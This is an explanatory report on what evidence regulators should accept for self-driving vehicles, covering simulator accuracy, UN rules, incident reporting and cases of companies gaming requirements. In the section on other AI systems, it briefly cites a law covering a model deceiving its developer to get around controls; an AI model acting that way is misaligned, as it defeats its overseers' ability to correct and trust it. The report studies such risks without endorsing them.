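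A simulator can be wrong in two ways. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, call it false confidence when a car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when the reverse happens. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can get someone killed. An overall rate of agreement hides the difference, as in this invented set of 100 tests:

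| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 90 | 2 |
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 4 |

This simulator gives the right answer 94% of the time, yet it misses two of the six real failures. A regulator should therefore ask how many failures the simulator predicted, how many it missed, how many false alarms it raised, and how many successes it predicted correctly.

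Realistic images aren't enough either. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, better images may make no difference to how the car drives, while a small timing error can decide whether a car that brakes late stops in time. Four things matter: what the sensors detect, how the system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. Only 61 of the 235 studies measured at least two of these, and only three measured all four.

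### An experiment with a small car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap between simulation and reality with a small car on an indoor track. They tested a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, and a second system that used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them. They ran the same tests with the real car and in a simulated copy of the car and track. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while a computer adds virtual objects to its sensor readings.

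When the obstacles were easy to see, both systems completed every run. The table shows the results of two other tests, one with obstacles on and just after a bend, and one in a room new to the systems. A failure means the car hit something or left the track.

| Test | Driving system | Failures with the real car | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles near a bend | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
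| Obstacles near a bend | Depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The same simulator produced both false alarms and false confidence. The depth-sensor system completed eight simulated runs without a failure. Taken at face value, that would give 95% confidence that it fails less than 31% of the time, but the real car failed in half its runs. When the researchers gave the planning software the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. The simulated sensor had been unrealistically good, and more runs with it would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

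The simulated car also turned too tightly, by about 14% in right turns and about 45% in left turns. The researchers suspect that the steering settings came from right turns. A check that used only right turns would have missed most of the error.

The experiment consisted of a few runs with a toy-sized car, and a carmaker's simulator should be much better than the one used here, so we can't infer from it how often industrial simulators are wrong. It does give developers good reason to keep the real sensors and simulate only what would be dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the road. But mixed reality still needs a car and a track, so a developer can't use it for millions of tests.

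### What the UN rules require of a simulator

Under the UN regulation of June 2026, manufacturers have to support their claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria".

These criteria are mostly about documentation. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* describes the draft of the sister technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can choose to adopt. The draft would require a manufacturer to state what its simulator is suitable for, list its assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors and explain any mismatch with real results. It set no minimum accuracy, but the quality of the simulation had to be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators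 and benefits from such rules, but plausibly argues that the draft set no minimum because accuracy depends so much on how the user sets up a simulator that products are very hard to compare.

The assessor can also use simulation for confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's claims. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an online database of vehicle rules, such tests should stay within the simulator's scope. If a company has checked its simulator only against dry roads in daylight, the assessor shouldn't rely much on a simulated drive through snow at night.

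*A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that some earlier UN regulations, on systems such as automated lane keeping, accept virtual tests only if the manufacturer validates the results against physical tests at the same facility.

As with a safety case, the company writes this documentation itself. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares several methods of assessing simulation models and finds that they rely largely on self-reported information, which outsiders have few ways to verify. Companies also have to decide how large an error is acceptable. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) compares a platform that combines real and virtual testing with real traffic. It reports broadly similar behaviour but stronger oscillations on the platform, and describes the differences as acceptable. They may be acceptable for testing whether a car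 stops at a red light, but not for testing how closely it can follow a lorry.

A regulator could get better evidence by choosing a few scenarios itself. The company would predict the results with its simulator, and officials would then watch the same tests on a track. The company couldn't tune its simulator to match tests it hadn't seen.

### Experience in another place

California lets truck developers count some miles from other states if the operating conditions there were the "same" as or "comparable" to those planned for California. The California DMV treats conditions as the same if they are identical, including the road type, lane layout, speed range, environment and traffic. Comparable conditions only have to be similar enough to show that the truck can operate safely in California. DMV officials judge comparability from the company's evidence on road type, speed and lane use, climate,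 and signs and markings.

The criteria for comparable conditions don't mention traffic, although how abruptly other drivers merge could matter as much as how clearly the lanes are marked. But the company has to supply the same kinds of data, including crashes, for out-of-state miles as for Californian ones, which matters because the department's routine crash reports cover only California.

Cars get no such credit towards their minimum mileage because California's city streets are complex. Experience probably transfers better between motorways in Arizona and California than between the streets of Phoenix and San Francisco. Truck developers also had little choice but to test elsewhere, because California banned heavy self-driving vehicles until April 2026. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* notes that Texas and Arizona already had rules for testing and deploying them. If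 California had refused all out-of-state miles, experienced companies would have had to start from zero.

The distinction is still crude, because miles driven in Nevada don't count for a self-driving car built only for motorways, even if they count for a truck on the same road. Comparing the roads each vehicle will use would be more accurate.

Suppose a company's cars have driven a million miles without a crash in one city, and it wants to move to another. About 90% of driving in the new city is like driving in the old one, but the other 10% involves trams, which the cars have never encountered. The company drives 50,000 miles in the new city without a crash, including 5,000 among trams. By the rule of three, this shows that the cars crash less than once per 1,700 miles among trams. If trams cause all the crashes, the limit for the whole city is about one crash per 17,000 miles, because only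 a tenth of the driving is among trams. The 50,000 local miles give the same limit on their own, so the million miles elsewhere do not improve it.

The company would do better to drive all 50,000 local miles among trams. If it had no crashes, the limit would be one crash per 17,000 miles among trams and about one per 170,000 miles for the city as a whole. Experience elsewhere is therefore most valuable when the company concentrates its local testing on what is different. But the company has to know what the differences are, and the important one may be something nobody has thought of.

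Whether experience elsewhere can replace local operation also depends on the driving system. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' experiment, an unfamiliar room with a different floor, background and track served as a miniature new city. The camera system, which had learned from 50 laps of the first room, failed every time in the second, while the depth-sensor system never failed. A regulator that compared only the two tracks would have missed this difference, which came mainly from how each system perceived its surroundings.

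International rules can give even more weight to evidence from elsewhere. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that countries applying a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals. This works well for seat belts, which do the same job in Germany and Japan. But a driving system approved in Germany has to handle different signs and traffic on the other side of the road in Japan, so a local authority would want evidence about those as well. The UN working group has listed a review of its mutual recognition provisions as a future topic, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

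### When the software changes

After a software update, a company's test record applies to a version of the system it no longer uses. Restarting the tests is the safest response, but it is rarely practical. If a small test fleet needs 50 days to cover California's minimum mileage, a company that updated its software every month and restarted each time would never finish.

Retesting only what changed is much cheaper. If engineers make the car drive more slowly on wet roads, they can repeat the tests in rain and keep most of the other results. This works best when the system has separate parts for detecting objects, planning a path and controlling the car, since engineers can compare what each part produces before and after the update. It is riskier for a single neural network that turns images into commands, because retraining it to handle cyclists better might also change how it responds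 to traffic lights. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their review that even with separate parts, good results for each part don't guarantee that the whole system works, because timing and errors in one part can affect another.

The review recommends experiments that compare targeted with full retesting and measure the effort saved and the important failures missed. Without such results, a regulator must rely on the developer's judgement of what an update could affect. A safety case can at least make this judgement explicit. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template for updates, in which the developer argues that the planned change is adequate, that its engineers have implemented and installed it correctly, and that its process for making changes is sound.

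The remaining option is to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version's record gives 95% confidence that the car meets its safety goal, and the developer is 99% sure that the update hasn't made it less safe. In the worst case, the two doubts add up and leave 94% confidence. If every update adds the same doubt, confidence could fall to 85% after ten updates and to 43% after a year of weekly updates. The developer has to keep collecting new evidence to make up for this loss.

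The developer also has to justify the 99%. It can run both versions through the same tests, but a reviewer needs to see the new failures as well as the totals. If the old version failed 40 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 30, the update may have fixed 20 failures and introduced 10 others, and those 10 may be more dangerous.

The UN working group hasn't settled this problem either. Its list of future topics includes "system updates and thresholds".

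### Shadow running

A developer can also try new software on real streets without letting it drive. In shadow running, a person or an older version of the software controls the car while the new version receives live sensor data and decides what it would do. The car records these decisions but doesn't carry them out. Shadow running is the driving equivalent of a hospital's silent trial, and it adds almost no risk for people nearby.

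Shadow running is especially good for testing perception. If a company drives its cars manually around the new city for a month, it can check whether the software recognises the trams and whether low sun or unusual road markings cause errors. It can also run two versions of the software on identical traffic and examine every moment when their outputs differ. A difference between the software's choice and the driver's isn't necessarily a software mistake, because the driver may have been wrong or both choices may have been safe.

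However, shadow running can't show how other people would have reacted. Suppose the software would have moved into a small gap between two cars, but the human driver waited. The driver behind the gap might have braked to let the car in, or accelerated and hit it. The recording contains neither reaction, because the car never entered the gap.

Running the software while a human drives doesn't show how the software's own errors would build up. If the software would have steered slightly too far left, the human still keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the software makes its next decision from a good position. On its own, it might have drifted further with each decision until it left the lane. Lambertenghi and colleagues' review describes the same limit for tests on recorded data, since a fixed recording can't show how a system's actions would affect what it perceives next.

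Engineers can put the recorded situation into a simulator and let the software carry out its decision. But the result depends on how realistically they model the other driver. Simulators that learn from recorded driving have the same problem, because they may reproduce a recording accurately and still be wrong about what happens when the car takes a different path. To find out how real drivers respond to the software, a company eventually has to let it drive among them, at first with someone ready to take over.

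## What should past incidents count for?

Past incidents are better evidence of what is wrong with a system than of how safe it is. A regulator can learn a lot from one well-described crash, even without knowing how far the company's cars have driven. But it needs a much more complete record to compare two companies, or to compare a car with a human driver.

### What a usable record contains

If a company reports that its cars had three incidents last year, a regulator can conclude little without knowing what the company counts as an incident, since one company might include every scraped bumper and another only injuries. The regulator also needs to know how far the cars drove, because three incidents in 5,000 miles is a much higher rate than three in five million. Severity and cause matter too. One crash only modestly weakens the statistical bound on a car's crash rate, but if the car crashed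 because its software can't recognise a fallen motorcyclist, the regulator has good reason to stop the trial.

Finally, the regulator needs some assurance that there were only three incidents. This is the hardest part to check, because the company usually holds the sensor data and employs the only witnesses.

### California's disengagement reports

Starting in 2014, California required companies to report each year how often their test cars disengaged. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a case where the technology had failed or where "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies also had to report each car's monthly mileage, the type of road, who or what had ended self-driving mode, and a plain description of the cause.

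Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* called the companies' reports the only way for the public to find out what was happening when public roads were used as laboratories. The reports' descriptions of causes were often informative. Delphi, a car parts maker, listed construction zones, poor lane markings, emergency vehicles and a failure to detect a traffic light.

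People used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, but the figures weren't all comparable. Delphi had 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or about one every 18 miles. Google reported one every 5,318 miles for the last quarter of 2015, up from one every 785 miles a year earlier, according to Automotive Fleet. Google's figure covered only one type of disengagement, so the gap doesn't show that its car was 300 times better than Delphi's.

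Companies had to decide when safety "required" a driver to take over. The California DMV later described the old rule as covering any deactivation, which is broader than its wording. Two companies could therefore count different events even if both reported honestly. They also tested on different roads, and the reports left out testing in simulation, on private tracks and in other states, as well as cars operating under deployment permits.

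A company could increase its miles per intervention by having its drivers intervene less. Imagine two companies that use identical software and each drive 10,000 miles. Each car gets into 20 awkward situations and would handle all but one of them safely. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they take over 20 times, once every 500 miles. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over four times, once every 2,500 miles. The second company appears five times better, although its software is the same and its drivers have exposed other people to more risk.

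FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) reported that developers had publicly called the figures irrelevant and inaccurate. When the California DMV published the last set, covering more than nine million test miles up to November 2025, it warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026).

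### What replaced them

The department dropped disengagement reports in April 2026 because it no longer considered them "the most meaningful metric" of safety. Companies had argued that disengagements overlapped with system failures and immobilisations but had the weakest connection with safety. Their argument was sound, although they also had an interest in ending a public ranking that embarrassed them. The table shows the main replacements.

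| Event | When a company must report it | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A safety driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably | Takeovers that the company classes as precautionary |
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in traffic and needs someone to retrieve or drive it | Shorter stops that still delay other people |
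| Hard braking | A test vehicle in self-driving mode slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Failures to brake, and any braking on slower streets |
| Collision | The crash meets the federal reporting criteria | Near misses |

The braking threshold is roughly half the acceleration due to gravity, and the car must also slow by about 7 mph. The car's computer can measure both, so companies have much less discretion over what to report than they had with disengagements. The department limited the rule to faster roads, where unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision, and wanted to avoid penalising sensible manoeuvres. As a result, a company doesn't have to report that its car braked hard for a child on a 25 mph street.

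Hard braking can also be the right response. The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* helps separate good braking from bad because it records what object the system identified as the reason for braking, how far away the object was and how quickly the car was approaching it. If the entry is often "no recognized object", the car may be braking for things that don't exist. The department also proposed collecting the cause of each event and what the company did about it, but dropped this because someone would have had to review every event by hand.

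Companies still have to judge what counts as a system failure. If every component is working but the car misjudges a gap, one company might report a failure and another might call the driver's intervention precautionary. The new count should include fewer irrelevant events than the old one, but companies could still lower it by classifying events in their own favour.

Police officers now supply some of the evidence. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must send to the California DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority (*AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Withholding the notice would be risky for the company because the officer knows it exists.

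Companies started sending the new monthly data only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the measures predict crashes. The immobilisation reports may be especially useful. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported adding details meant to show how stopped vehicles affect emergency crews and railways. In July, the head of the federal road safety regulator warned companies about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026)).

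### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. The order covers crashes in which a self-driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that a company now has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, an airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing. Previously, companies had one day to report crashes involving deaths, hospital treatment or vulnerable road users, but NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days.

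For less serious crashes, companies now report monthly, and only if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved or if the self-driving vehicle hit something. They no longer have to report every minor bump from another driver. A company's crash count could therefore have fallen in mid-2025 without any change in how its cars drove. (California has written the June 2025 criteria into its own rules, so they will continue to apply there even if NHTSA withdraws its order.)

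These reports are a poor basis for comparing companies. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. They can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the description of what happened.

Jang (2026) examined 2,450 of these crashes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and found that even the details companies publish can mislead. A researcher who looked for driverless crashes by selecting reports that list no driver would find 455 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 and one from any other company, mainly because Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, listed a remote operator instead. Towing is also an unreliable sign of severity. Only the self-driving vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159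 in which the other vehicle was. Jang attributes this to companies towing cars that can't resume driving themselves, even if they have little damage.

Companies also write the descriptions. At least 20 of 112 descriptions of crashes in which an airbag deployed didn't mention the airbag. When Jang used an AI model to extract details from the descriptions, it identified the self-driving vehicle as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 cases where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. A regulator who relied on the descriptions alone would think the vehicles had performed better than they did.

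The reports are much better for finding defects, which is their intended purpose. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a self-driving car company, after 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit objects partly blocking the lane. Only one crash caused an injury, which was minor. Avride replied that its incident rate per mile had steadily declined. This may be true, but a falling rate doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles to replace software that could make them change lanes without yielding.

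### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rate can be compared with human drivers' rate. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 crashes involving any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, and crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent. The table shows the injury crashes by type, regardless of who was at fault.

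| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes. A careful driver can do less to prevent these when the car behind is at fault. In Jang's sample of more serious rear-end crashes, which covers all companies but is mostly Waymo's, self-driving vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front.

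The comparison has several weaknesses. Waymo chose the method, although other researchers can check the crash reports it used. Waymo also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of crashes that people don't report to the police. This is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

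Empty cars also skew comparisons of injuries. Jang found that 52% of the driverless vehicles in crashes had no passengers, so there was nobody inside to hurt. This accounted for about 42% of the difference between self-driving and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that caused an injury. Airbag deployments are probably a fairer measure because they depend mainly on the force of the impact.

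Independent evidence supports a substantial reduction. Jang cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that used insurance claims, which don't depend on crash reports, over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, so modern vehicles alone don't explain Waymo's advantage.

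Deaths are harder to compare precisely because, at the national rate, human drivers would have only about three fatal crashes over this distance. Analysts also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark excludes motorways too. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence about its own cars on the city streets it serves, but not about other roads or other companies' cars.

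Crash rates aren't a practical test for new applicants, because California's 50,000 test miles are too few to distinguish a car as safe as Waymo's from one no safer than a human driver. At that stage, officials will learn more from the causes of failures and near misses.

### Punishing reports and ignoring them

Near misses are the easiest events to hide. If every report delays a permit, managers have a reason to record near misses as routine interventions, and safety drivers soon learn which reports are unwelcome. The company with the most honest staff then looks the most dangerous. But if reports have no consequences, a careless company can submit dozens, change nothing, and save the money that a careful company spends on repairs and extra testing.

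Aviation reduces the fear of punishment by separating the people who collect reports from those who punish mistakes. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the contents. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty. Accidents and crimes aren't protected. The system produces many reports of near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about, but reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports can't show how often something happens.

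Medical trials use past incidents for a different purpose, which is to protect the next patient. Researchers write stopping rules before the trial, and if too many patients suffer a specified harm, they pause it whether or not anyone made a mistake. A regulator could do the same for cars. Suppose it accepts an average of one minor collision per 100,000 miles and pauses any trial that has three in its first 100,000. A trial of a car that just met the standard would have an 8% chance of being paused, while a trial of one that crashed five times as often would have an 88% chance.

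A public trial could use both stopping rules and protected reporting. Stopping rules suit events that leave evidence outside the company, such as injuries, police reports and insurance claims. Protected reporting suits near misses, but it should protect the safety drivers and engineers who report them, not the company. An airline pilot gains little from making a mistake and then admitting it, but a company might save money by reporting faults instead of fixing its cars if reporting let it escape all consequences.

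A company's own incident reports should count against it mainly when they reveal a serious danger or a fault it has failed to fix. Concealing an incident, as Cruise did by giving an incomplete account of its 2023 crash, should count against the company more than the incident itself would have. Regulators need to check some vehicle logs at random, since a penalty for hiding incidents won't deter a company that expects to get away with it.

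Companies would also risk less by reporting incidents honestly if the consequences were smaller. California can now restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in bad weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company that reports trouble in fog might therefore lose permission to drive in fog rather than its whole permit.

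### Incidents involving other AI systems

For most other AI systems, outsiders don't know how many incidents occurred or how much people used the system. The AI Incident Database collects mainly news reports of harm. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous chatbot than an obscure program that rejects benefit claims, and many victims never learn that AI was involved. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that systems are getting worse, that more people are using them, or that reporters are paying more attention.

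Suppose a database contains 20 reports of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. That is one report per 500,000 health conversations if the chatbot has had 10 million of them, but one per 500 million if it has had 10 billion. Neither figure is the true error rate, because most dangerous answers probably never reach the database.

New laws will produce more reliable records of a few severe events. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Officials can use these reports to find dangerous patterns across companies, but the law doesn't require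 developers to include how much their models are used in total. The public will see only anonymised summaries.

Even incomplete incident records can help a regulator decide whether to grant a permit. The regulator could ask the developer of a medical chatbot to search them for failures of similar products, turn each relevant failure into a test, and explain any tests its own system still fails. The developer should get very little credit for an absence of recorded incidents. To get credit for a low incident rate, it should have to disclose, at least confidentially, how many relevant conversations people have had with the system and how the developer checked them for harm.

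## How have applicants gamed the requirements?

Companies and researchers have got round evidence requirements by arguing that a rule didn't apply to them, leaving out bad news, supplying false data and picking the best of many results. Some of this was fraud, and some was legal. The table shows what is proven, what is lawful or disputed, and what is only alleged or possible. Two cases, Volkswagen's emissions tests and a chatbot leaderboard, didn't involve public trials, but the same methods would work on the internal test results an applicant submits.

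| What someone manipulated | Case | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rule applied | Uber in California, 2016 | The state rejected Uber's legal argument, but no court ruled on it |
| Whether the rule applied | Tesla's supervised ride service, from 2025 | Disputed, but no regulator has found that it breaks the testing rules |
| What the regulator heard | Cruise's crash reports, 2023 | Cruise admitted filing a false report |
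| The data behind a trial | Duke University's cancer trials, 2007–2010 | A federal office found that a researcher had falsified data |
| How difficult the testing was | California's minimum mileage | Possible under the wording, with no documented case |
| How fast the testing went | Amazon's delivery drones, 2021–2022 | Former employees' allegations, which Amazon denied |
| How a product behaved in tests | Volkswagen's diesel cars, 2009–2015 | Volkswagen pleaded guilty |
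| Which results became public | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | The leaderboard's rules allowed it |

### Uber's argument that its cars weren't autonomous

On 14 December 2016, Uber launched self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. The California DMV wrote to the company the same day, ordering it to "cease the operations" until it had a permit, according to Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

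The permit wasn't difficult to get. Consumer Watchdog reported that it cost $150 and that holders agreed to give the state accident data and disengagement reports. The group suspected that Uber didn't want the public to see those reports, but offered no proof.

California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". Uber argued that its cars didn't meet this definition because someone in the driver's seat had to monitor them. *Uber defies California, keeps self-driving cars rolling* (2016) reports that Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work, compared the cars to Teslas with Autopilot.

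The literal wording of the definition gave Uber some support. But a safety driver monitors the prototype, so under Uber's reading hardly any company would have needed the permit California had created for testing with safety drivers. At least 23 other companies, including Google, Ford and Tesla, had obtained one.

A week after the launch, the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 Uber cars. It said the cars weren't properly marked as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). Uber then trucked its fleet to Arizona, where companies needed no special permit. By March, the company had changed its mind and was preparing to apply for a California permit, according to Reuters' *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017).

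Uber benefited because the definition seemed to depend on whether a person was watching the car, and because a company that disliked one state's rules could move to another. One state acting alone can't stop companies from moving, but California has since dealt with the problem in the definition. Under the California DMV's current rules, the presence of a person who monitors the car "shall not affect" whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle.

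### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was travelling at about 45 mph and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict that she would cross its path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to do emergency braking if that would only make a crash less severe. It relied on the operator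 to brake in those cases, but she was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB concluded that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

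Uber switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In autumn 2017 it reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Managers rarely checked the recordings from cameras in the cars, which could have shown them that operators were looking away.

Arizona had no way to find any of this out in advance. When Uber began testing there, the state required only that someone inside or outside the car could direct its movement if necessary. The governor's 2018 order on driverless testing took effect 17 days before the crash, but Uber didn't have to submit a written statement under it because its cars had an operator. The transport department also had no process for checking such statements.

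A California permit might not have prevented the crash. At the time, the permit relied heavily on the company's own assurances and allowed testing with one person in the car. A more thorough review could have checked how the car responded to someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians intending to cross there, and a test with a moving dummy would probably have exposed the problem. When Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

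### Tesla's supervised cars

In July 2025, Tesla started a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area that it called Robotaxi. A human driver sits at the wheel and uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that can steer, brake and change lanes but needs the driver's constant attention. This is Level 2 automation, and California's rules for autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3, where the system does all the driving in at least some conditions.

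Insurance Journal's *No Mention of Robotaxi as Tesla Launches Ride-Hailing in San Francisco* (2025) explains that driver assistance doesn't require an autonomous vehicle permit in California, because the human is expected to be in control at all times. Tesla's passenger permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services, covers only ordinary vehicles with human drivers. Fuentes, Pena and Behle (2025), in *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, quote the commission as saying that Tesla may not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle "with or without a driver". If its cars were classified as autonomous instead of driver-assisted, Tesla would have to stop the service or get different permits.

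Tesla has held a California permit for testing with a safety driver since 2014. But in 2025 it logged no autonomous test miles in the state for the sixth year in a row, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). It has logged 562 miles since 2016. Waymo logged more than 13 million between 2014 and 2023, when it received approval to charge for driverless rides.

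The service has nevertheless given Tesla's software plenty of practice with paying passengers. Electrek (2025) quotes a filing in which Tesla said that almost all of its California rides had used the software "at some point". Tesla can charge for these rides, which a testing permit would forbid, and it doesn't have to send California the operating data that permit holders must provide. (The federal crash-reporting order covers driver assistance, but with narrower criteria than for self-driving systems.)

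Tesla opposed a California proposal to extend some reporting duties to driver assistance in ride services, saying that treating driver assistance and autonomous driving alike would "confuse consumers". Electrek pointed out that Tesla itself used the names Full Self-Driving and Robotaxi to sell a system that required a driver.

Without the state's data, outsiders have to rely on what Tesla publishes. Tesla says that a driver using the software is seven times less likely to have an accident. As Electrek explains, critics object that Tesla compares mostly motorway driving with a national average for all roads, and counts only crashes severe enough to trigger airbags or seat-belt tensioners.

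Tesla has a reasonable legal case. A driver is responsible for each car, carmakers sell many other driver-assistance systems without testing permits, and requiring permits for all of them would cover many ordinary motorists. Unlike Uber in 2016, Tesla also has a regulator's approval for the service it says it is running. On the public evidence, Tesla's conduct is at most lawful avoidance of the testing rules.

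The legal classification is a poorer guide to the risk to other road users. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that the human remains legally responsible even when the software does most of the driving. But someone who watches software drive well for hours can stop paying attention, as Uber's operator did in Tempe, and pedestrians are no safer because the driver is legally in control.

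California's 2026 rules could change how Tesla's software is classified. They define an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Level 3 or above, so a prototype that still needs supervision can count if its maker aims to build one that doesn't. Officials may consider demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media sources. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly promised driverless taxis in California, which would be relevant evidence. But Tesla could reply that the software it uses there today is designed for a supervising driver, whatever its later plans. The wording lets officials decide how closely a product must be connected to a company's future plans to count.

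Avoiding the permit system also makes it harder for Tesla to reach the 50,000 miles it needs before driverless testing. To count miles from its ride service, Tesla would have to describe them as autonomous testing, which would contradict its reason for operating without the other permits. It has instead questioned the minimum mileage and the requirement to test on California's roads.

Musk has often suggested that regulation is the main obstacle to a robotaxi service in the state. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the department, told Reuters that "regulators are ready, and they are not". A department spokesperson later told InsideEVs that it had received no new application from Tesla for driverless testing.

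### Cruise's incomplete reports

Cruise had its permits, but it withheld the most important fact about a crash, which was that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian, who landed in front of the Cruise car. The car ran her over and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over to the side of the road.

The first impact would have been hard for any driver to avoid completely. The dragging was much stronger evidence of a fault, because the car misjudged the type of collision and then moved when it should have stayed still. A regulator deciding whether other Cruise cars could stay on the road needed to know about the dragging.

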